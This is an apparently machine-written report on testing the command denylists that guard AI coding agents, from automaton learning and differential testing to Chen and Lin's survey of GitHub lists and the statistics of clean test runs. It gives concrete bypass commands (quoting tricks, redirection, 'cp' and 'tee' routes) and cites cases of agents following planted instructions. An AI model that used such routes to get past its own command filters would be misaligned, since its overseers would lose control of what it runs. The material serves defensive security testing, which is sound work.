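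A learning algorithm tells the states apart by submitting inputs that combine different beginnings with different endings. Each cell in this table gives the filter's verdict on one beginning followed by one ending.

| Beginning | nothing | `h` | `ch` | `uch` | `ouch` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `t` | allow | allow | allow | allow | refuse |
| `to` | allow | allow | allow | refuse | allow |
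| `tou` | allow | allow | refuse | allow | allow |
| `touc` | allow | refuse | allow | allow | allow |
| `touch` | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

No two rows are the same, so the six beginnings lead to six different states. The algorithm then adds one character to each beginning to find out how the states connect. The text `tot` produces the same row as `t`, so reading a `t` after `to` leads to the same state as a single `t`.

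L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, is based on this idea. An improved version needs at most about *n*<sup>2</sup>(*k* + 1) + *n* log *m* verdicts, where *n* is the number of states, *k* the number of characters in the alphabet and *m* the length of the longest counterexample the algorithm processes. For the touch filter and 95 printable characters, this limit is about 3,500 verdicts.

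Most of this effort goes into characters that all have the same effect. For example, after `to`, every character except `u` and `t` takes the filter back to the start. In *Back in Black*, Argyros, Stais and colleagues (2016) developed a version that tries a few characters in each state and assumes that the rest behave like the largest group, until a counterexample shows otherwise. It needed on average about 15 times fewer queries than L* on 15 regular expressions from two firewalls, with between 7 and 179 states.

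Both algorithms also need to know when the model is right. In theory, they submit the whole model and receive either confirmation or a text on which the model and the filter disagree. No real filter offers this service, so Argyros and colleagues used a grammar of attacks instead. For the touch filter, the grammar would describe commands that create `mark`. The method repeats three steps:

1. Calculate whether the grammar contains a command that the model predicts the filter will allow. If there is none, stop.
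2. Submit one such command to the real filter. If the filter allows it, report a gap.
3. If the filter refuses it, the prediction was wrong, so use the command to correct the model and start again.

An early model of the touch filter might predict that the filter allows everything. The method could then submit `touch mark`, update the model when the filter refuses it, and later submit `> mark`, which is a gap. Each command submitted this way either finds a gap or improves the model, whereas a refused command in a random test reveals little about the rest of the filter.

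Argyros and colleagues ran this method with a general SQL grammar against five live firewalls. For each one, it found a valid statement that got through. The search took a few queries on four of the firewalls and about 40 on the fifth. But the grammar contained ordinary SQL as well as attacks, so such a statement was easy to find.

A harder experiment combined two firewall rules and used a small grammar of known attacks. Whenever the method found an attack that got through, the researchers removed it from the grammar and started again. The method found such an attack in each of the first three grammars and none in the fourth, after about 1,800 queries each time. The researchers had the rules, so they could confirm by calculation that the fourth grammar contained none.

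The paper also measured how much of a filter the method reconstructs when there is no gap to find. The test was favourable because the grammar was the filter's own set of forbidden texts. Even then, the method recovered about 90 per cent of the states on average, and only 9 per cent for the largest filter.

The method can stop while a gap remains, because it checks the grammar against the model and the model may be wrong. Argyros and colleagues give the example of a filter that rejects every text except one long random string. In the worst case, a method that uses only the filter's verdicts needs an exponential number of guesses to find that string. The method also cannot find a route that is missing from the grammar.

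A tester who has the rules doesn't need to learn them. They can take the commands the grammar describes and remove those the rules block, which leaves exactly the ones the rules allow. Learning is more useful for a closed product, or for checking that the filter's code applies its rules as written.

Lathouwers, Everts and Huisman adapted the idea to sanitizers, which rewrite dangerous input instead of refusing it. In *Verifying Sanitizer Correctness through Black-Box Learning*, they compared the learned model with a model of the intended behaviour. More recently, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) examined a related method that looks for bugs while it is still learning the model.

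### Comparing the filter's parser with a shell

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to programs that should agree and investigates every disagreement. For a command filter, the programs are the filter's parser and the shell that will run the command.

The tester can prepare a container in which names such as `touch` and `cp` run a small program that only records the name it was called by and its arguments. The shell runs a generated command there, and the test compares the recording with the parser's output. For `touch {mark,note}`, Bash passes two arguments to the program, while a parser without brace expansion predicts one.

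A disagreement may not be a gap, so the tester still has to run the command with the real programs and check whether the filter allows it and `mark` appears. The recorder doesn't capture redirections or commands built into the shell, so the test should also compare the files the shell opens. Because the recorder prints nothing, a command substitution that depends on a program's output will expand differently than in a normal run.

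ShellFuzzer shows that shells can misclassify scripts as valid or invalid. It has one generator of valid scripts and two of invalid ones, and it raises an alert if the shell rejects a valid script, accepts an invalid one or makes a memory error. The main experiment raised 203,460 alerts. Grouping alerts with the same generator, failure, exit code and error message reduced these to 11 groups. Felici and colleagues judged 8 genuine, and the maintainer of mksh confirmed 7.

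In all five confirmed logic errors, mksh accepted a script that it should have rejected, such as one with a calculation missing its closing parentheses. A filter that ignores malformed commands, on the assumption that the shell will reject them, could have a gap wherever the shell is this lenient. None of the logic errors recurred when the researchers ran the failing scripts in Bash, KornShell and Dash, so the test has to use the shell installed on the machine. The generators left out commands such as `rm` to protect the test environment, so the results don't cover scripts containing them.

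ShellFuzzer compares a shell with the standard, not with a filter's parser. *SFADiff*, by Argyros, Stais and colleagues, comes closer to comparing a filter with its target, in this case a firewall with a web browser. It learns an automaton for each program and searches for texts on which the two models differ. It then tries those texts on the real programs and uses any false predictions to correct the models. The method found three previously unknown differences between two firewalls and several major browsers. All three allowed a working attack, because the browser ran code that the firewall had not recognised.

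### Candidates from a language model

The methods so far recombine routes that someone has already put into a grammar or a starting population. A language model can suggest programs the tester hasn't considered, because its training data includes manuals and examples for a wide range of software. This can help find the less common commands that denylists often omit. Chen and Lin, for example, describe a project whose denylist covered only the most common commands for its purpose.

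The tester tells the model the forbidden effect, the starting state, and which shell and programs are installed. If the assumptions allow it, the tester also shares the filter's rules. Ordinary software passes each suggested command through the filter and runs it in a fresh container. The next request to the model includes the results and any error messages.

With rules against "touch" and `>`, the model might generate `mv note mark`, which renames `note` to `mark`. This fails in an empty directory because there is no `note`. Given the error message, the model could then generate `cp /dev/null note; mv note mark`, which creates `note` before renaming it. The filter allows this command and `mark` appears, so the denylist has a gap.

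For `mark`, running a suggested command shows whether it works. The model's claim that it works is not evidence, and a bad suggestion wastes only one run.

Running the model's tests does not show what the model left out. It may omit a rarely used option that starts another program, as the language model in Caruca did with `sort`. It may also omit a project's own scripts unless the tester includes them in the request. When the model does produce a new route, the tester can add it to the grammar so that the generator combines it with other spellings and steps.

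### Repair and retest

Each command that gets past the denylist should be shrunk to a simpler one that still gets past, then kept as a permanent test. Adding a rule to a denylist can't open a gap, but replacing or narrowing an old rule can, and so can changing the filter's parser. The saved tests catch a known gap if it returns.

Passing those tests doesn't show that a repair is general. Suppose the search finds `cp /dev/null mark`, and the filter's author considers three rules. The exact rule blocks only that text, the pair rule blocks any text containing both "cp" and "mark", and the broad rule blocks any text containing "cp".

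| Command | Creates `mark`? | Exact rule | Pair rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cp /dev/null mark` | yes | rightly blocked | rightly blocked | rightly blocked |
| `cp /dev/null ./mark` | yes | gap | rightly blocked | rightly blocked |
| `cp /dev/null ma"rk"` | yes | gap | gap | rightly blocked |
| `cp note copy` | no | rightly let through | rightly let through | needless block |

All three rules pass the permanent test. To show that the exact rule is too narrow, the tester varies the found command's spacing, quotation marks, path and source file, and keeps the variants that still create `mark`. The author of the repair should see only some of these. If the new rule blocks the variants its author saw but allows many of the others, it matches the examples rather than the route they share. The tester should also run harmless commands to measure how many the broad rule blocks needlessly.

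Automatic repair involves the same trade-off. In *Automatically Repairing Web Application Firewalls Based on Successful SQL Injection Attacks*, Appelt, Panichella and Briand generated new firewall rules from attacks that had got through. According to the abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research library, the rules blocked between 54.6 and 98.3 per cent of the attacks already found, and wrongly blocked between 0 and 2 per cent of legitimate requests in most cases. The blocking rates cover only known attacks, so they don't show how many attacks from a new search the repaired firewall would block.

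The tester therefore has to attack the repaired filter again, with a fresh budget and knowledge of the new rule, which can help the tester decide where to look. In *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, July 2026), a security researcher describes a series of patches to a coding agent's safety checks, each followed by a new finding.

When a filter changes, SFADiff can start a new search from its model of the old filter and correct that model where the new filter differs. On nine rules from successive versions of two firewalls, this reduced the number of times the learner had to check a whole model by a factor of about 50 on average, but required about 15 per cent more ordinary queries. Three rules account for most of that average, so the median reduction, a factor of about 5, is a better guide to what a tester can expect from a typical repair.

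## How incomplete are the denylists in use?

In June 2026, Chen and Lin used a language model to look for gaps in denylists that people had written for their own coding agents. They collected 1,709 lists from public GitHub repositories, containing 13,332 rules, about eight per list. They tested seven kinds of file operation. For every kind, most lists that blocked one way of performing the operation allowed at least one other.

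### How the search works

Chen and Lin built an automatic pipeline, called CmdNeedle in the first version of their paper and ShellSieve in the second. It identifies the operations a denylist blocks and those each program on the machine can perform, then looks for overlaps.

The seven operations are reading a file (printing its contents), writing given text to a file, creating a file, deleting one, copying one, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Chen and Lin left out network access because testing it would require imitation servers. They also left out running code, which has no single visible effect on the file system. The pipeline examines both the commands named in the denylists and the programs installed on the machine, in four steps:

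1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the command's help text and manual page, along with any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. It proposes operations that the command could perform without help from other commands on the same line, and the arguments each would need. If the command comes from a denylist, the list must block it with those arguments.
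2. The pipeline fills in file names, plants marker values and runs the command in a sandbox. It then checks whether the operation took place.
3. If the check fails, the model receives the output and error messages and can revise its proposal, up to five times.
4. The pipeline compares the operations that the list blocks with those that other programs can perform. A program that the list allows and that can perform a blocked operation counts as a gap.

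To test for reading, the pipeline puts a marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the program's output. For deletion, it creates a file and checks whether the file is gone afterwards. For a permission change, it requests permissions that differ from the file's current ones, so a command that does nothing fails the test. The checks ignore warnings and error codes, because a program that prints a secret file and then reports an error has still read the file.

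If the pipeline were applied to the touch filter, it would first establish that `touch` can create a file with any chosen name. It would then examine the other programs on the machine and report `cp` as a gap once the model proposed `cp` arguments that create a new file.

The full evaluation ran in a Debian 13.5 container with the standard GNU utilities, took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. At that price, an administrator could repeat such a search after every software update, but Chen and Lin have not yet released their code or data.

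### Failure rates

Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists that target an operation miss at least one command, depending on the operation. A list that blocks only deletion counts only towards the deletion rate, so these are not shares of all 1,709 lists. More lists target deletion than any other operation.

The remaining lists, between 1.4 and 31.0 per cent, count as fully blocking the operation. This means only that the pipeline found no gap.

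The paper's definition of "fully blocked" contains a stray negation. As printed, it requires a list to block at least one command that performs the operation and also to block none of them, so no list could qualify. Some lists do qualify in the results, so the results must follow the intended meaning, which the paper's next sentence gives correctly. One passage also gives the number of lists as 1,731 instead of 1,709, with the same number of rules. The paper's second version still contains both mistakes, though a difference of 22 lists would hardly affect the rates.

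Chen and Lin found 24,453 GitHub repositories with denylists for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 142 for Codex, where the feature was new and still experimental. To save time, they drew 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories at random. The resulting set of lists is not representative of those on GitHub, because Claude Code accounts for about 95 per cent of the repositories found but has much less weight in the combined rates.

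The breakdown by agent partly makes up for this. Each of the three agents had a failure rate above 46 per cent for every operation, and none did consistently better than the others.

Popularity made some difference. Chen and Lin divided the projects into three groups by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest failure rate for four of the seven operations. But that group contains only 11 lists, so a single list can change its rate by nine percentage points or more. The lowest failure rate for any operation in any group was about 44 per cent.

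### What the search leaves out

The pipeline assumes that each rule matches commands perfectly, so it doesn't count gaps that arise when the shell rewrites a command after the filter has read it. It also checks only programs stored on disk. For the touch filter, it could report `cp /dev/null mark`, but not `to"uch" mark`, which relies on the shell removing the quotation marks, or `> mark`, which names no program. A person might try either of these simple commands before the rarer programs that the pipeline finds.

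The test machine also had less software than most programmers use, and each additional program may add a gap.

For these reasons, the number of missed commands is a lower bound. The failure rates, however, could fall as the search improves, although Chen and Lin claim they can only rise. A better search could also find more operations that the listed commands perform. Lists that block those operations would then be counted, and any that blocked them fully would lower the rate. The effect is probably small because the rates are so high.

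The pipeline's last step could also produce false gaps. Chen and Lin describe this step as a simple comparison of two sets of operations, applied to any program the list allows with at least some arguments. Suppose a list refuses every command whose text contains `.env`, the usual ending for files that hold passwords and other settings. The list allows `cp` on other files, and `cp` can print a file's contents. A comparison of operations alone would report `cp` as a gap, even though the list refuses any `cp` command that names a `.env` file. The software may make a further check that the paper doesn't describe. Until the code is available, nobody else can confirm the claim that every reported bypass is real.

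### What the authors of the lists wanted

To call a denylist incomplete, we need to know what it was supposed to block. Chen and Lin inferred each list's aims from its rules rather than asking the people who wrote it. They treated an operation as a target if the list blocks at least one command that performs it.

This can attribute aims to authors that they never had. Someone whose denylist blocks `curl`, a program that downloads files, probably wanted to restrict network access, which isn't one of the seven operations. But `curl` can also save what it downloads, so the pipeline could record file creation as one of the list's targets and then count every other program that creates a file as a gap.

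A rule may also be meant to block less than the operation inferred from it. Someone who blocks `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation, may be content for the agent to delete single files. Under the study's definition, this list still counts as targeting deletion and failing to block it, because `rm note` works.

Chen and Lin defend their method with two assumptions about people who write denylists. The first is that someone who wants to block an operation will list at least one command that performs it. This is plausible, but the method depends on the converse, that someone who lists such a command wants to block the operation. The second is that people keep their denylists short to avoid disrupting work. A short list is less likely to block an operation by accident, but even a single rule can block several operations if it names a versatile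 program.

The failure rates therefore count both oversights and operations that the denylist's author didn't intend to forbid. The study doesn't show how many of each there are. A researcher could find out by asking a sample of denylist authors which effects they wanted to prevent and recalculating the rates for those effects alone.

The rates also don't show how often a gap would matter in practice. A list can miss 200 programs and still prevent most accidents if the agent rarely runs those programs. Chen and Lin count a list as a failure if it has a single gap, which makes sense because they assume an adversary who knows the whole list.

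### Why lists miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why commands are missing from denylists. Denylist authors may not know that a command exists, may leave a versatile command off the list because they need it for other work, or may not realise that a command they know can perform the operation.

To test whether people who write denylists overlook unfamiliar commands, Chen and Lin ranked commands by popularity using the Debian Popularity Contest, which collects statistics on the software that Debian users install. Less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses. Chen and Lin say in one sentence that this held for all seven operations, but in another that deletion was an exception.

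The test may not measure what authors overlook. It appears to count a command as a bypass if the command gets past even one list. With so many short lists, almost every program that can perform an operation will be missing from at least one, so the result may mainly show that less popular programs are more likely to be able to perform these operations. A better test would take only the programs that can perform an operation and compare how many lists omit each one.

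Chen and Lin compared 35 versatile commands, which perform several of the operations, with 109 that perform only one. The versatile commands got past a median of 664 lists, and the others a median of 281. If we pick one command from each group at random, the versatile one gets past more lists about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the effect is small on the scale that Chen and Lin use.

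They conclude that denylist authors deliberately leave out versatile commands. But a command that does more things has more chances to be a gap, even if authors don't consider versatility when choosing commands. Suppose one list targets reading and another targets writing, and neither author has heard of two programs, one that can only read and one that can read and write. The first program gets past one list, and the second gets past both. Comparing the two groups separately for each operation would remove this effect, but it still wouldn't reveal the authors' reasons.

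The third explanation was that a command's main purpose hides what else it can do. To test this, the researchers used the TLDR pages, which are short guides to each command's most common uses. They compared commands whose page mentions an operation against those whose page doesn't.

| Operation | Bypasses where the page mentions the operation | Bypasses where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 45.0% | 15.3% |
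| Write | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Create | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| Delete | 35.1% | 3.7% |
| Copy | 75.0% | 4.0% |
| Change permissions | 40.0% | 1.3% |
| Change owner or group | 40.0% | 1.3% |

Chen and Lin reject the explanation because bypasses are more common among commands whose page mentions the operation. But we would expect this whatever denylist authors know, because only a command that can perform an operation can be a bypass for it. A command whose page describes copying files can usually copy them, while most other commands cannot.

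The percentages also don't show which group contains more bypasses, because the paper doesn't give the group sizes. If the pages for 5 commands mentioned changing permissions and the pages for 300 others didn't, the table's percentages would give 2 bypasses in the smaller group and about 4 in the larger one, so most of the bypasses would be hidden uses.

So all three explanations remain possible. The study shows that lists omit many programs, but its evidence about the reasons is weak.

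### The cost of completing a list

Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands each list would have to block to close the gaps they found.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

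Even the list that covered reading most thoroughly lacked 200 commands that can read. To cover every operation it targets, a list would need 180 more commands on average, and as many as 603. The average is below 200 because some lists don't target reading.

The table doesn't fit well with the versatility test, which covered only 144 commands in total. Chen and Lin do not explain how closing the gaps for reading alone could take at least 200.

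The figures for permissions look too low. Debian's standard software includes more than three shells and utilities, such as `nohup` and `xargs`, that can start any program named in their arguments, including `chmod`, which changes permissions. The pipeline may have excluded them by requiring each command to change permissions by itself, or the model may not have listed them. Someone who added three commands to a denylist because of this table would probably still leave gaps.

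The number of missing commands is only a rough guide to the work of blocking them, because one rule can cover many commands. If the files to protect have a recognisable name and the filter allows patterns that start with a wildcard, one rule can refuse every command that contains the name, whichever program it uses. That rule would still miss a command that builds the name from variables or reads a whole directory. Codex's prefix rules begin with the name of a program, so whoever writes them would have to list the programs.

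Writing the rules may be a smaller problem than the useful commands they would block. Programmers constantly use many of the programs that can read a file, and blocking 217 of them outright would leave an agent unable to do much. Chen and Lin did not measure how often the lists blocked harmless commands, so their study doesn't show whether any of the lists could be completed and remain usable.

### Evidence from particular products

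Even developers who know their own agent well can omit a program. Chen and Lin found that a built-in list in Claude Code's auto mode lacked a standard utility that can run arbitrary code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic. When a command matches the list, a language model decides whether to allow it, even if the user's allowlist would have approved it.

Other evidence comes mostly from companies that sell security products, and its headlines overstate how much of it concerns denylists. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026), a survey for the security company Adversa AI of eleven popular open-source agents, found that ten left the step from agent to shell open to attack. Only five of the ten relied on a filter that matched the text of commands. The other five had no such filter or relied on a container that users could switch off. The attacks also depended on the language model following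 planted instructions, and on settings that let commands run without a person's approval.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gave up its denylist. After Naamneh and Gold reported several ways round it, the company told them it would retire the feature in version 1.3 (*The Denylist Delusion*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that an allowlist would replace it. Cursor had at first replied that users should add more commands to their lists. Chen and Lin's counts, made a year later, suggest how many that could be.

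In October 2026, developers and researchers published five security advisories about coding agents and a related software kit within four days. According to *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), two concerned allowlists whose software parsed a command differently from the shell, and three concerned how the tools started other software. None involved a program missing from a denylist, though a denylist that parsed commands in the same faulty way could fail too.

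## What does a test run without failures prove?

A search that finds no gap in a denylist may have missed one. This applies to Chen and Lin's search of the lists they counted as fully blocking an operation. If the test commands are chosen at random, statistics can put an upper bound on the filter's estimated failure rate for commands chosen the same way, but cannot show that no gap exists.

Suppose three rules are added to the touch filter in response to earlier tests, so that it now refuses any command that contains "touch", `>`, "cp" or a double quotation mark. Every command from the worked test's grammar that creates `mark` contains at least one of these, so tests using that grammar will never find a gap. However, `tee mark < /dev/null` contains none of them and still creates the file. The `tee` utility copies its input to a file, and `<` makes the shell take that input from the empty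 file `/dev/null`.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the gap rate, the share of the generator's commands that are gaps. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them include no gap is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

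The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications.

The table gives the limit for several numbers of clean tests, and the time they take on one machine at a second each.

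| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the gap rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 seconds |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 50 minutes |
| 2,995,731 | one in a million | 35 days |

The tester can save time by running only the commands that the filter allows, since a refused command cannot be a gap.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the gap rate could still plausibly be about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the probability of at least one gap in another 1,000 commands drawn in the same way is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

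The 63 per cent assumes a gap rate at the top of the plausible range, so it is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95 per cent limits can mislead when people reuse them in further predictions. A forecast needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each gap rate was before the test. If all rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the chance of a gap in the next 1,000 commands is 25 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the chance to 13 per cent. The paper recommends basing the prior on what is already known about the problem.

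A tester also needs a prior to say how likely it is that the generator can produce no gaps at all. Suppose the tester initially gives equal odds to gap rates of zero and 0.1 per cent. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the rate is zero is about 95 per cent. But if the alternative is a rate of one in a million, the same tests raise that chance only from 50 to 50.1 per cent.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on the statistics of random testing, describes a disagreement about what a clean run shows. Hamlet and Taylor argued that, however long a random test runs without failures, we cannot claim any degree of confidence that no vulnerability exists. Böhme replies that testing can show the absence of bugs with a likelihood that we can estimate. He estimates the chance that the next input exposes a bug, which can be tiny even if a bug exists, so both positions are defensible. But an adversary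 who can choose the input cares whether a gap exists, which is Hamlet and Taylor's question.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits can produce one that is far too pessimistic. If a tester runs 3,000 tests without a failure on each of ten kinds of command, the upper limit on the failure rate for each kind is 0.1 per cent. For an equal mixture of the ten kinds, averaging these limits gives 0.1 per cent, but the 30,000 tests together support a limit of 0.01 per cent.

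### What the limit depends on

The formula assumes independent tests. Suppose a tester draws 30 commands at random and makes 100 variants of each by changing the spacing. If all the variants of a command succeed or fail together, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The worked test draws its commands independently, but they can get longer during the run, so the gap rate can change. The limit then applies to the average rate over the whole run. After a repair, the tester has to restart the count with newly drawn commands, because the new rules may work only on the old commands.

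The oracle also has to recognise every gap. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles. If it misses one kind of gap every time, the test sets no limit on that kind. An undecided result could also be a gap. If the filter allowed 10 of the 3,000 commands and those 10 timed out before creating `mark`, it is cautious to count them all as gaps, which raises the limit to about 0.57 per cent.

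Even with a perfect oracle, the result applies only to the host states tested, so it may no longer hold after someone installs a new program.

The limit also depends on how often the generator produces each kind of command. Suppose one kind of command that the denylist misses makes up 1 in 100,000 of the generator's commands but 1 in 100 of those a particular user types. A run of 3,000 tests has only a 3 per cent chance of including such a command, while the user will probably type one within a day or two of ordinary work. Drawing the test commands from that user's logs would remove this mismatch, at least while the user's habits stayed the same.

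### Routes outside the generator

Whether tests expose a gap depends heavily on the generator. For example, two ways to create `mark` are with `cp`, which the repaired filter blocks, and with `tee`, which it allows. The table shows how likely 3,000 tests are to expose this gap, depending on how often the generator uses `tee` to create the file.

| Share of commands that use the `tee` route | Chance that 3,000 tests find the gap | Chance that `tee mark < /dev/null` gets through |
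|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

In the first row, even a billion clean tests would provide no evidence about `tee`. The statistical limit would still be correct, because the rate of gaps among the commands the generator produces is zero.

The last column is the same in every row because an adversary doesn't draw commands from the generator. One who knows about `tee` can use it on the first attempt, so a gap rate of 0.1 per cent doesn't mean an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

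Böhme states the same restriction for fuzzers, programs that test software with large numbers of generated inputs. All his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A tester also cannot always work out what the fuzzer is unable to reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that no general method can decide whether a given piece of code is reachable.

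### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

When a random test does find gaps, the number of times each kind appears helps to estimate how many further discoveries to expect. For this purpose, two gaps are of the same kind if they shrink to the same command. Suppose 2,000 tests find several kinds of gap, and 12 of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new kind is

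12 / 2,000 = 0.6 per cent

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking the German Enigma cipher. It works because any of the 2,000 tests could have come last. A test that came last would have revealed a new kind of gap only if no other test had found the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 tests.

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a test produces kind *i*. After *n* tests, the average value of the estimate is the sum over all kinds of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The true chance of a new kind averages the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is slightly smaller, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

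Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, call the estimate an upper bound for this reason, but it can easily be too low in a single run. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With samples of 25, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true value averaged 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53 per cent of the samples.

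With samples of 100, the proportion rose to 89 per cent because about 89 per cent of the samples already contained all 20 defects. In those samples, the true chance of finding a new defect was zero, so the estimate could not be too low. When a sample lacked one defect, the true chance was 5 per cent, and the estimate could reach that only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once. On average, fewer than one did, so the estimate was too low in nearly every sample that lacked a defect.

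The same paper points out that the meaning of the estimate depends on where the commands come from. If a generator produces them, 0.6 per cent is the chance that its next attempt finds a new kind of gap. If they come from a record of what users ran, it is the chance that a user's next command finds one. The record must include every occurrence of each bug, because a list with one entry per bug would make every bug look rare.

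The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind. If every different text counted as its own kind, `> mark` and `> ./mark` would be two kinds, and the estimate would rise. With the original touch filter, the worked test finds three kinds of gap, each many times, so the estimate is zero. This is correct for the grammar, which can't produce any other kind, but `tee` would still get through the filter.

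### Testing as species discovery

Böhme's paper treats testing as a form of ecology. A tester wants to know how much of a program's behaviour the inputs missed, just as a biologist who catches animals in a forest wants to know how many species the sample missed. The tester can therefore use the Good-Turing estimate even when a test finds no failures, by counting ordinary behaviours instead. For a command filter, these could be the different combinations of programs started and files changed.

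The tester classifies each command by its behaviour and by whether it is a gap. If no gap has appeared, every class that contains gaps is still unseen. The chance that the next command is a gap therefore cannot exceed the chance that it falls into an unseen class. The tester estimates the chance of an unseen class from the number of classes seen exactly once. Böhme calls the chance of exposing an undiscovered error the residual risk.

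He demonstrated this by running a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths through the program exactly once, which gives an estimated 7 in a million chance that the next input would reach a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had found no crashes, the number of paths reached exactly once had fallen to 95, and the estimated chance was 0.8 in a million.

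If AFL drew its inputs independently, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate after 24 hours much lower, at about 0.024 in a million. The path estimate is higher because most new paths don't crash. But it also shows whether the run is still reaching new behaviour, which you can't tell from the number of clean tests alone.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many classes remain unseen. If *f*<sub>1</sub> classes appeared once and *f*<sub>2</sub> appeared twice, the estimate is approximately *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). After 12 hours, AFL had reached 70 paths exactly twice, so the formula gave an estimate of about 1,427 undiscovered paths. AFL found only 448 more during the rest of the week. The others may exist, but the early estimate was a poor predictor of how many paths AFL would find in that time.

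Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual estimate can be wrong because one input often reaches many new pieces of code together, and the estimate counts each of them. In their example, the hundredth input reaches a long new section of the program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code that no other input reached. There are 3 of these, so the estimate is 3 per cent.

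This correction reduced the median error to about a fifth on eight real programs. The reduction ranged from 98 per cent for the database SQLite to 5 per cent for the image library libpng. Someone testing a command filter would benefit from the same correction when counting behaviours, because one script can start many programs for the first time.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an automated search to evolve better estimators for the basic problem. In one set of simulations with six distributions, their mean squared error was between 50 and 93 per cent of Good-Turing's. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) addresses tests that measure a quantity, such as a difference in resource use, and estimates how large that quantity could become. That method doesn't suit the test for `mark`, because its result is only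 yes or no.

### When the search adapts

All these calculations are unreliable if the tester uses earlier results to choose later commands, as an adversarial search does. In the earlier example of a gap with three parts, a search with feedback on each part needed at most 300 attempts to find the gap. After 299 unsuccessful attempts, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 per cent for the gap rate, but the next attempt is certain to succeed.

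Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL adapt to a lesser degree. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such searches, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search proceeds. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer.

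Corrections for this bias exist, but their estimates differ widely. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs in 24-hour runs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The other two gave estimates that were too high, by average factors of about 70 and 30, and the one with the smaller error used the correction for linked discoveries. People waste testing time when the estimate is too high and may trust software they have barely tested when it is too low.

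One proposal is to wait until the number of classes seen once equals the number seen twice, on the assumption that adaptation has little effect by then. If all classes are equally common, the two numbers become equal when the average class has appeared twice. Out of 1,000 classes, about 271 have then appeared once, 271 twice, and 135 not at all, so the number seen once is a safe upper limit on the number unseen. But if there were another 1,000 classes so rare that the test never reached them, the two numbers would become equal at the same point, with 1,135 classes unseen and still only 271 seen once.

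It is not yet known whether real programs behave well enough for this rule. Two papers describe relevant experiments that the researchers had yet to carry out. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare adaptive and purely random fuzzers at the point of equality, and to use artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping the same run into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes. A reliable estimate should hardly change with the interval length.

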